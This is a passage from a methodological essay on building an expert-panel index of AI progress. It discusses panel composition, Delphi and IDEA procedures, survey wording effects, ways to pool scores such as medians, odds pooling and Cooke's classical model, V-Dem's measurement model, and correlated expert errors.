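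This bias could run in either direction. A laboratory gains if investors think its technology is about to transform the economy, but it may lose if regulators think the same technology is about to become dangerous. Some employees also say things that are unlikely to help sales. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Neither is typical of laboratory staff, since Palisade found people through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number who work on safety.

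The main argument against excluding employees is that they have seen systems nobody else has. When Turner spoke of internal OpenAI models solving open mathematical problems, he was describing systems that an outside panelist could not have tried. Caruso asks his panel to score the "global frontier", the most advanced AI anywhere. An outsider must either score only the public systems or guess about the rest. Scoring only the public systems would do little harm if the delay between building a model and releasing it stayed constant, because the index would run a few months late. But companies can hold back a model longer when they think it dangerous, so the index could be furthest behind at the most important moments.

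Employees usually can't describe unreleased systems because they have signed confidentiality agreements. A score reveals much less than a description, so a panel is one of the few ways for outsiders to benefit from what employees know. But readers can't tell whether an employee's score of 0.8 reflects a remarkable unreleased model or bias from holding stock options in the company.

This seems a good reason to keep employees out of the headline number, but not to ignore them. A publisher could ask them the same questions and report their median separately. If the insiders' median were 0.7 and the outsiders' 0.5, readers would see a gap that a single panel would not show, even if they didn't know its cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel is more inclusive, with 339 members drawn from industry as well as academia (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal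 Expert AI Panel*). Saeri and colleagues also admitted people with commercial interests, but kept them out of designing the study and analysing the results.

The exclusion rule also leaves gaps. Q16 PBC asks only that panelists not work at the laboratories, which would admit a former employee who kept her shares, an investor, or an academic with a grant from one of the companies. People outside the industry have motives too. A safety organisation may raise money more easily when AI looks dangerous, and a professor who has argued for years that current methods will fail may not want to admit that they work. Asking every panelist to declare such interests would cover more cases than asking where they work.

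### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

After choosing the panel, the organiser has to decide whether its members may influence one another. Delphi, the IDEA protocol and SHELF all begin with private answers but differ in what happens next. Suppose an organiser wants to know what share of 200 unpublished office tasks the best AI system will be able to complete at the end of 2027.

A Delphi exercise follows the steps that Dalkey and Helmer used at RAND. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. One expert might answer 40 per cent and write that AI still loses track of long jobs. The organiser then sends the panel an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. From it, she might learn that half the panel answered between 50 and 75 per cent, and read that newer systems keep notes for themselves. She can then privately change her answer or keep it. After a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers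 stop changing, the organiser summarises the final answers, often by a median.

Saeri and colleagues ran their study this way, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymized written reasons. The software filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

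The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman and other researchers developed in Australia, adds a conversation. Its letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and answers privately, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The expert above might answer 25, 70, 40 and 80 per cent. Asking for the limits first discourages people from fixing on one number and adding a narrow margin around it.
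- **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. The experts compare evidence and check that they have understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
- **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private.
- **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second answers by a formula.

The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan designed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, to help small groups reach agreement in meetings led by a facilitator. The experts first study a shared file of evidence and write down their judgements alone. Each gives a range of plausible values and then divides it, for example by naming the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The facilitator turns each expert's answers into a probability curve and shows all the curves to the group. The experts discuss the differences and try to agree on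 one curve to record as the group's result, which should be a curve that a rational, impartial observer would accept after hearing the whole debate.

The imaginary observer lets a stubborn expert compromise, because she can keep her own opinion while accepting that a fair listener would give some weight to her colleagues' opinions. But the result records only the uncertainty that the group agreed on, so an index meant to publish the spread between experts would also have to keep their private first answers. SHELF also takes hours for a few questions, whereas the Singularity Index's volunteers are expected to give a few hours per quarter. IDEA would fit such a panel better, since it keeps the experts' final answers separate and one video call could cover the discussion.

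### Are independent answers better?

Caruso chose none of these procedures. His panelists score alone and never revise after seeing other answers. He wants to avoid anchoring, where people stick too close to the first number they hear, and cascades, where each person copies those who spoke earlier. Two experiments support opposite conclusions about this choice.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. The students estimated facts such as the length of Switzerland's borders and its number of murders in a year, and earned money for accuracy. They answered each of six questions five times, without talking to each other. Between answers, they saw no estimates for some questions, the group's average for others, and all the individual estimates for the rest.

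The students' estimates stayed about as diverse as before when they were not shown other people's estimates. Seeing those estimates moved the students' answers closer together and made the students more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

For example, if the true answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 130 and 150, their average is 105. After seeing one another's numbers, they move to 102, 104, 106 and 108. Each of them is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 105. Their range no longer includes the true value, so anyone who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will be misled. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger, in which a crowd settles firmly on a value that can be far from the truth.

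The example also shows why evidence that individuals improve doesn't settle the matter. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports an experiment in which people worked online in groups of six, and their median error in one task fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 points out of 100 over three rounds. But an index publishes the group's answer, and a fall in individual error doesn't establish that the group's answer improved.

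In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people to answer eight general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. The audience then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

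Averaging the answers of four groups gave about half the error of averaging the 1,400 initial answers from all the groups with complete records. The final private answers also improved, with individual error falling by 31 per cent on the questions that people had discussed. On the undiscussed questions, averaging the second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 per cent, so a second attempt alone can't explain the improvement.

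The two results are compatible because the participants received different information. Lorenz's students saw numbers without reasons, so they could move towards the majority but couldn't tell whether the majority knew anything. Navajas's groups could hear reasons, such as that someone had climbed the tower or that a guess implied an absurd number of floors. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement. The groups' answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first guesses, so discussion had shifted the central estimate as well as narrowing the range.

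The groups were also separate. People within each group became more alike, as in Zurich, but the groups drifted further apart, and averaging across them cancelled some of their errors. In Zurich, information passed among all twelve members of a group, so there was no separate group to offset their errors. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether social influence helps or hurts depends on both the structure of the network and the estimates people start with.

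A panel of ten would gain little from copying Navajas's design. One or two group answers were no better than the independent answers of five or ten people. Group answers beat those of ten independent people only when there were three groups, or fifteen people. Results from questions like the height of the Eiffel Tower also may not carry over to AI, because somebody in the audience may know the height, while nobody on an AI panel knows the distance to superintelligence. AI researchers also know one another's reputations, so a famous panelist could influence a discussion more than a stranger in an auditorium did.

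Independent scoring has a drawback that neither experiment measured. If two panelists define superintelligence differently, private scoring leaves the misunderstanding in place, while a discussion would probably expose it within minutes. Caruso could have panelists answer privately, briefly discuss definitions and evidence, and then answer privately again. This would keep most of the protection that independence gives him and correct such mistakes. He could publish the medians from before and after the discussion, so that readers could see whether the panel had learned something or merely converged.

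### How wording changes the answer

A single questionnaire can contain two versions of what looks like the same question. In its surveys, AI Impacts asks some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines.

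Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close together. They are decades apart in every survey:

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
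| 2024 | 1,580 after screening | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents the first survey, which put the occupations date 122 years away. The table converts that figure into a calendar year. In the 2024 survey, changing "task" to "occupation" moved the answer by 56 years, whereas eight years of AI progress, including the arrival of ChatGPT, had moved the date for tasks by 19 years.

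Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know why answers about tasks and occupations differ, but offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they think machines will take over last, which may remind them of obstacles. Some may think of physical work only when they read "occupation", or may imagine machines replacing workers despite instructions not to.

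The forecasts also depend on how the survey asks about time. Half the respondents name the years by which a milestone will have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached. The other half give the chance that it will be reached by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the first method gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight in their published date.

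Changes over time are more trustworthy, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. Both dates moved closer between 2022 and 2023 and again between 2023 and 2024. But in the first interval one moved 13 years closer and the other 48, so even the size of a change depends on the wording. An index maker who improves a question between waves should ask both versions together at least once, so that the effect of the new wording isn't mistaken for a change in AI.

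The largest wording effect comes from a 2023 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent. Others saw examples of rare events, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

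This comparison changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. AI Impacts doubts that it undermines the 5 per cent figure from its own surveys. Somebody who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5 per cent, which can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. These are good replies, but they show only that researchers meant more than one in a million. The examples may have pulled the public's answers down too far, or the percentage scale may have pulled them up.

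The Singularity Index has no questions about rare events, so an error of this size is unlikely there. But its scale runs from 0 to 1, and a panelist who has no idea how far AI has come can answer 0.5 and appear to hold a moderate view. A "don't know" option would separate those panelists from people who think AI is halfway.

### When computer scientists rated AI on a test for adults

The OECD offered that option in an exercise with much more concrete questions. Its Survey of Adult Skills tests how well adults in many countries read and use numbers. The OECD asked computer scientists to judge whether AI could answer each question on the test, rather than testing AI directly. It did this in 2016 and again in 2021, and published the later results in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023).

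Eleven computer scientists took part in the 2021 exercise, and four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI joined them for the number questions. They rated the questions separately online, discussed the results as a group, and could then change their ratings, so the procedure was close to Delphi with a meeting in the middle. They had to assume that developers could spend at most a year and a million dollars preparing a system for the test. Without that limit, one expert might have judged existing products while another judged what a huge research programme could build.

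With so few raters, the way "don't know" answers are counted can change a result considerably. Suppose six of eleven experts think AI can answer a question, two think it can't, and three don't know. Leaving out the three gives 75 per cent "yes", while counting them as "no" gives 55 per cent. Leaving them out is fairer, because ignorance about a system isn't evidence that it would fail. But the publisher should say how many it left out, since if nine of the eleven didn't know, the result could rest on only two experts.

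The experts judged that AI could answer about 80 per cent of the reading questions, up from about 55 per cent in 2016, and about two thirds of the number questions. They largely agreed about reading but split over numbers, because they interpreted the test differently. Those who imagined a separate program for each type of problem tended to be optimistic, while those who thought the test required one system for all the problems, including those with tables and pictures, were more doubtful. The average of two thirds falls between the two groups' answers.

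This exercise was less demanding than an index of distance to superintelligence, because every item was a real test question with a correct answer and anyone could later check the experts' judgments by giving the test to a machine. Even so, the experts discovered only through discussion that they disagreed about what counted as "AI".

### Making experts use the scale in the same way

Written level descriptions reduce such misunderstandings. Saeri and colleagues described their five levels of harm in detail, so that "catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. They tested the descriptions by asking six experts to think aloud while using them. The test showed that the original threshold for "catastrophic" losses, 10 billion dollars, was too low, because some harms already cost more than that in a year. They raised the threshold to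 100 billion but left the upper limit for "severe" losses at 10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of 50 billion dollars had no level to choose.

Descriptions can also fail when they leave out what an expert must judge. The list of 24 risks included harm to AI systems, but the descriptions covered only harms such as death, financial loss and damage to democracy. Experts had to adapt the category for human rights, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn against taking the low ratings to mean that experts consider the risk unimportant.

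Even with good descriptions, one panelist may be stricter than another about what counts as meeting them, and an index with only one object to rate can't correct for this the way a country rating can. *Anchoring vignettes* give panelists more to rate. They are short descriptions of invented cases, which every respondent scores on the same scale as the real one. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues (2004) used them to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. When asked directly, the Chinese respondents reported more influence than the Mexicans. But the Chinese respondents also gave higher scores to invented people with little influence. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's answer with that respondent's vignette scores, the order reversed. V-Dem uses vignettes with its country specialists for the same reason.

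An AI index could describe three invented systems. System A answers questions well but can't complete a job that takes more than an hour. System B can work on a software project for a week with occasional help. System C can run a research programme for a year without supervision. Two panelists score them alongside today's real AI:

| | System A | System B | Today's AI | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
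| Strict panelist | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Generous panelist | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The panelists who scored today's AI at 0.4 and 0.6 agree about AI and differ only in how they use the numbers, since both put it slightly above System B and well below System C. They would have disagreed about AI if the more generous panelist had placed it above System C.

This works only if panelists all understand the invented systems in the same way and each judges them by the same standard as the real one. The first condition is hard to meet because AI abilities are so uneven. A panelist who thinks learning from experience matters most may want to know whether System B can do it, and may rank a weaker system that learns above a stronger one that doesn't. That ranking would still be useful because it would show the publisher that panelists disagree about what superintelligence requires, a disagreement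 that adjusting for strictness can't correct.

Vignettes can also show whether the panel's standards rise as AI improves. The publisher asks panelists to score the same three invented systems in every wave. System B doesn't change, so if its score falls from 0.55 to 0.45 over two years, the panel's standards have risen. If the score for real AI stayed at 0.6 over the same period, real AI would have improved even though its score didn't. Vignettes do give the panel more work. Three systems in each of five domains add fifteen scores per wave, so a quarterly index might include vignettes for only one or two domains at a time.

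## Combining the experts' scores

Once a panel has answered, the publisher has to turn a column of numbers into one. Suppose ten experts score today's AI in a single domain, such as autonomy, and give these invented scores:

0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.95

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The ten scores add up to 5, so their mean is 0.50. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth scores, is 0.475. A trimmed mean leaves out some of the lowest and highest scores before averaging. Without the 0.20 and the 0.95, the other eight scores average 0.481.

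These results are so close that the choice hardly seems to matter, but they react differently when experts change their minds:

| | Original scores | 0.95 becomes 0.75 | All but the middle two rise by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.519 |

If the most enthusiastic expert lowers her score to 0.75, only the mean falls. Her score is still the highest, so the trimmed mean still excludes it and the median still counts it only as one of the five in the upper half. Using either the trimmed mean or the median protects the headline figure from a panelist who gives an extreme score to influence it.

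But the same protection can hide a real change. In the last column, eight of the ten experts think AI has advanced, and the median doesn't move. If only the expert at 0.50 had changed their score, to 0.54, the median would have risen to 0.495. The Singularity Index uses a median and may have as few as ten panelists, so two people in the middle could decide its quarterly change. A trimmed mean seems a better compromise for a panel this small. The publisher should choose a rule before seeing the scores, so that it can't pick the result it likes.

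### Pooling probabilities

Other rules become available when experts give the probability of an event. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the same event at 1 per cent and 10 per cent. The mean is 5.5 per cent. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

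pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The two experts' odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of their product, 1/891, is about 1/30, which gives a pooled probability of 3.2 per cent. This is closer to the more confident expert's 1 per cent, which makes sense if she needed strong evidence to go that low. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives this as a reason for the method, but adds that plain averaging often beats more sophisticated rules, which tend to fit the quirks of past data.

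The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 per cent. Suppose exactly one of three companies will win a contract. One expert gives them 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and another gives them 10, 10 and 80. Pooling the odds for each company separately gives 40, 10 and 40 per cent, a total of 90. Plain averages give 45, 10 and 45, a total of 100. The publisher can rescale the three pooled results to add up to 100, but then the result for one company depends on how the question divided up the others.

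Neither kind of average accounts for experts having different evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50 per cent, see independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Both averages give 80 per cent, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, reaching 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

*Extremising* tries to recover the missing confidence by pushing the pooled probability away from one half. The usual formula works with the logarithms of the odds:

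pooled log-odds = γ × average log-odds, with γ greater than 1

With γ = 2, the two experts' 80 per cent becomes 94 per cent. But if both had read the same evidence, 80 per cent was already right, and extremising would make the probability too high. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule is exactly correct. Multiplying the odds is correct when the experts have independent evidence and both start from a probability of one half. The geometric mean is correct when both experts repeat the same evidence. The plain average is correct when each expert describes a different possible case and only one case applies.

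Experts on real questions usually share some of their evidence, so a moderate push should often help. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for a mathematical model of forecasters with different information, that a small push is more likely to help than to harm. However, one half can be the wrong point to push away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20 per cent of days. If the average forecast is 30 per cent, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the push should raise it, but the usual rule would lower it, away from one half.

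### Why a distance is not a probability

The Singularity Index's scores look like probabilities, but they measure progress. An expert who scores autonomy at 0.95 thinks that AI has covered most of the distance, not that something is 95 per cent likely. The geometric mean of odds treats her score as odds of 19 to 1 and gives 0.523 for the ten scores. If she changes her score to 0.75, or 3 to 1, the result falls to 0.477, more than twice as far as the mean fell. With γ = 2, it falls from 0.547 to 0.455, so in both cases one expert's revision moves the result from above the halfway point to below it.

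Extremising also has no justification here, because 0.5 on this scale means that AI has covered half the distance, not that the expert has no information. If two experts with different evidence both conclude that AI has covered 0.6, their agreement is a reason to be more confident in 0.6, but not to publish 0.7. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* extends the method to quantities other than probabilities by pushing the combined forecast away from the quantity's long-run average. The forecaster estimates that average from repeated or similar questions, such as rainfall over many days, but no such series exists for the distance to superintelligence.

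A publisher who wants to use these rules could ask for a probability instead, such as the chance that a public model will complete a named set of tasks by the end of the year. Even then, it isn't settled which rule to use. Earlier analyses averaged the researchers' probabilities. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses the median instead, but its author is "quite uncertain" which method is most appropriate.

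### Cooke's classical model

All these rules can treat experts as equally good. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology and his colleagues proposed testing the experts first and giving more weight to those who did well. Along with the questions under study, the experts answer *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. In one exercise for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

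An expert usually gives three values for each question: a low one that she thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers if she judges her own uncertainty well. The *calibration score* measures how well the results fit that pattern:

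T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should have. T is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts get this probability from the chi-squared distribution, which has three degrees of freedom when there are four intervals.

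Suppose Anna and Ben answer ten seed questions. Anna's four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 true answers, so her T is 1.5 and her score is 0.68. Ben's ranges are too narrow. His intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 true answers, so his T is 15 and his score is 0.002.

An expert could protect her calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an *information score*, which rewards narrow ones. For each question it is:

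Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the fraction of a common background range that interval k takes up. The background range covers the true answer and every value that any expert gave, plus 10 per cent at each end. The expert's information score is the average over all seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score. If Anna scores 0.68 for calibration and 1 for information, and Ben scores 0.002 and 2, the products are 0.68 and 0.004, and Anna gets over 99 per cent of the weight. Calibration affects the weights more than information does because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a few times. The analyst may also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts below it, choosing the cut-off at which the combined panel scores best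 on the seed questions.

The weights apply to whole probability distributions, not to the experts' low, middle and high values. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both ranges. For the beef question, the average of 48 experts' middle values was 533, but the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200 with either equal or performance-based weights.

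### Testing the weights

In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this proves little, because the comparison used the same seed questions and scoring formula that had set the weights.

Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions that matter, so they set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies, leaving out one seed question at a time. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of them, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not in a later analysis of 40.

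Cooke objects that leaving out one seed at a time is unfair to his method. Suppose a coin has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80 per cent and another at 20 per cent, so they earn equal weight and their pooled forecast is 50 per cent, which is correct. If the tester leaves out one tail, the first expert appears better and gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32 per cent. The method is then tested on the omitted tail, so each omission gives more weight to the expert who thought the omitted result less likely.

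Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80 per cent of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies and found that performance weights scored better in 42. The performance-weighted pools scored better because they were much more informative, although they were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted pools, with average calibration scores of 0.43 and 0.54 respectively.

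Cooke co-wrote both papers and judged his method by his own formula, so a simpler measure is useful. On 570 predictions from the same 49 studies, the average of the experts' median estimates had a typical error 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool of distributions and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them properly, with a smaller gain from weighting the experts by performance.

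Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to weight experts by it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports their argument that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform.

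Cooke and colleagues later used these data to test whether experts differ only by luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so each artificial expert was a random mixture of real ones. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others on seed questions, though it doesn't establish that they are better on the questions of interest or that ten seeds are enough to identify them.

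The size of the gain also depends on how the analyst uses the scores. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts. With the optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the pool did little or no better than equal weights on new questions, whereas it clearly beat equal weights without the cut-off. Weighting probably also matters less for a carefully chosen panel. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), where language models serve as the experts, equal averaging is competitive when all the models are strong, and the advantage of Cooke's weights becomes clearer when some are unreliable.

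### Seed questions for AI progress

A good seed question for an AI panel needs an exact answer that arrives soon. The organiser could run public models on a private set of tasks before the wave, keep the results secret, and ask the panel what percentage the best model completed. For the infrastructure domain, it could ask how many megawatts the largest AI data centre will draw at the end of the quarter. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will be the "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040, but that question would make a bad seed. Even milestones that seem concrete can make bad seeds. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades old forecasts of AI milestones, found it "hard and subjective" to decide when AI had first reached them.

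AI seeds would also tend to depend on one another. If a laboratory releases an unexpectedly strong model, the true answers to ten questions about AI performance may all be higher than the panel expected. An expert who missed that one surprise would look as if she had made ten separate mistakes. Calleo estimates that in three studies about conflict and the economy, sets of 18 to 21 related seeds held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Ben's ten seeds held only as much information as five independent ones, his calibration score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06, which is still low but no longer convincing evidence that he is overconfident.

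Even ideal seed questions couldn't test what each expert means by superintelligence or reveal the true "distance closed". With a panel of ten, Cooke's method could also give one expert all the weight. The published reading would then be that person's score, and the promise of confidentiality would be hard to keep. A publisher would do better to keep equal weights and use the seed questions to report how often the true answers fall within the panel's ranges.

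### V-Dem's measurement model

V-Dem, the democracy project, estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is from the ratings themselves, without needing to know any true answers. For example, it asks experts to rate how free a country is from political killings on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "somewhat respected" and 3 means "mostly respected". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that experts may draw the line between "somewhat" and "mostly" in different places even when they agree about the country.

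The model assumes that each country has a hidden true level, z, and that an expert perceives z with some random error. She gives rating k if the level she perceives lies between her personal thresholds τₖ₋₁ and τₖ. Her reliability depends on σ, the typical size of her errors. The probability of each rating is then:

P(rating = k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a random error falls below a given size. Suppose a country's true level is 1.0 and two experts both have a σ of 0.5. The lenient expert's threshold for "mostly respected" is 0.8, and the strict expert's is 1.2. The lenient expert will choose that rating or a better one 66 per cent of the time, and the strict expert 34 per cent, although they perceive the country equally well.

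A computer searches for the thresholds, reliabilities and true levels that together best explain all the ratings. The model then gives less weight to experts whose errors seem large. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, show how simple averages can go wrong when experts use a scale differently. But because the model estimates reliability largely from agreement with other experts, it can treat a lone dissenter as unreliable even when that expert is right.

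The method requires experts to rate some of the same cases, and these shared cases must link the whole panel. If five experts rate only Norway and five others rate only Chad, nobody can tell whether Chad's lower ratings reflect worse conditions or stricter experts. In V-Dem, about five experts rate each country in each year, but most rate only one country. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate additional countries and uses anchoring vignettes.

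A ten-person panel rating one object lacks this overlap. On a five-level scale, each expert has four thresholds and a σ, so ten experts have 50 unknowns. AI's true level is another, but one wave produces only ten ratings. Adding three invented systems brings the total to 40 ratings and 54 unknowns. More waves would supply more ratings, but if AI stayed near the middle of the scale, they would provide little information about experts' upper and lower thresholds. A computer can still produce an answer by adding assumptions about what experts are usually like, but those assumptions would largely determine the result.

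The publisher could make a simpler correction by assuming that each expert is too strict or too generous by a constant amount. It would then need to estimate only ten such amounts and four true levels from the 40 ratings. It would still need the three invented systems, because ratings of a single system can't show whether an expert is strict or has a low opinion of that system.

### Errors that experts share

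None of these corrections removes an error that the whole panel makes. If every expert overestimates AI after seeing the same impressive demonstration, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean all rise together. The formula for the variance of a mean shows how much this matters. If n experts have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, then:

variance of the mean = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

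More experts reduce only the second term. Suppose a typical expert's error is 0.26, and the correlation is 0.3:

| Number of experts | Typical error of the mean if errors are independent | Typical error if the correlation is 0.3 | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 3.3 |

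Increasing the panel from 10 to 100 experts lowers the error only from 0.16 to 0.14, and adding more experts cannot lower it further. The spread of the scores does not reveal this shared error, because it moves all the scores in the same direction. The ten invented scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, about what these assumptions predict. A publisher who assumed the errors were independent would divide that standard deviation by the square root of ten and report a typical error of 0.07, less than half the true figure of 0.16.

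The correlation may be lower in practice. Cooke and colleagues mention that the statistician Kevin Wilson examined older studies and found very few experts with large error correlations. Those studies covered many fields, though, and AI experts' errors may be more correlated because they all follow the same few laboratories and read the same announcements. A publisher could estimate the correlation for its own panel by checking how often the experts miss in the same direction on seed questions.

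If the correlation is high, the publisher should recruit experts of different kinds rather than more of the same kind. Suppose the ten experts come from two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them. The typical error of their mean is 0.12, lower than the error for a hundred experts from one group.

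## Combining domains into one number

A publisher that covers five domains still has five numbers to combine after pooling its experts' answers. Makers of country rankings have long faced the same problem, and the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes their methods. It divides the work into ten steps, from defining the subject to drawing the charts. Four of them largely determine what the total means: choosing the domains, putting them on one scale, weighting and combining them, and testing how far the result depends on these choices.

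### What each step assumes

A publisher that chooses domains for an index assumes that together they cover the construct and that none of them measures something else. An index of general intelligence with no domain for physical skill implies that robots are irrelevant, whether or not the publisher intended that.

*Normalisation* puts the domains on a common scale, so that megawatts and test scores can go into the same average. One common method is min-max:

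normalised score = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

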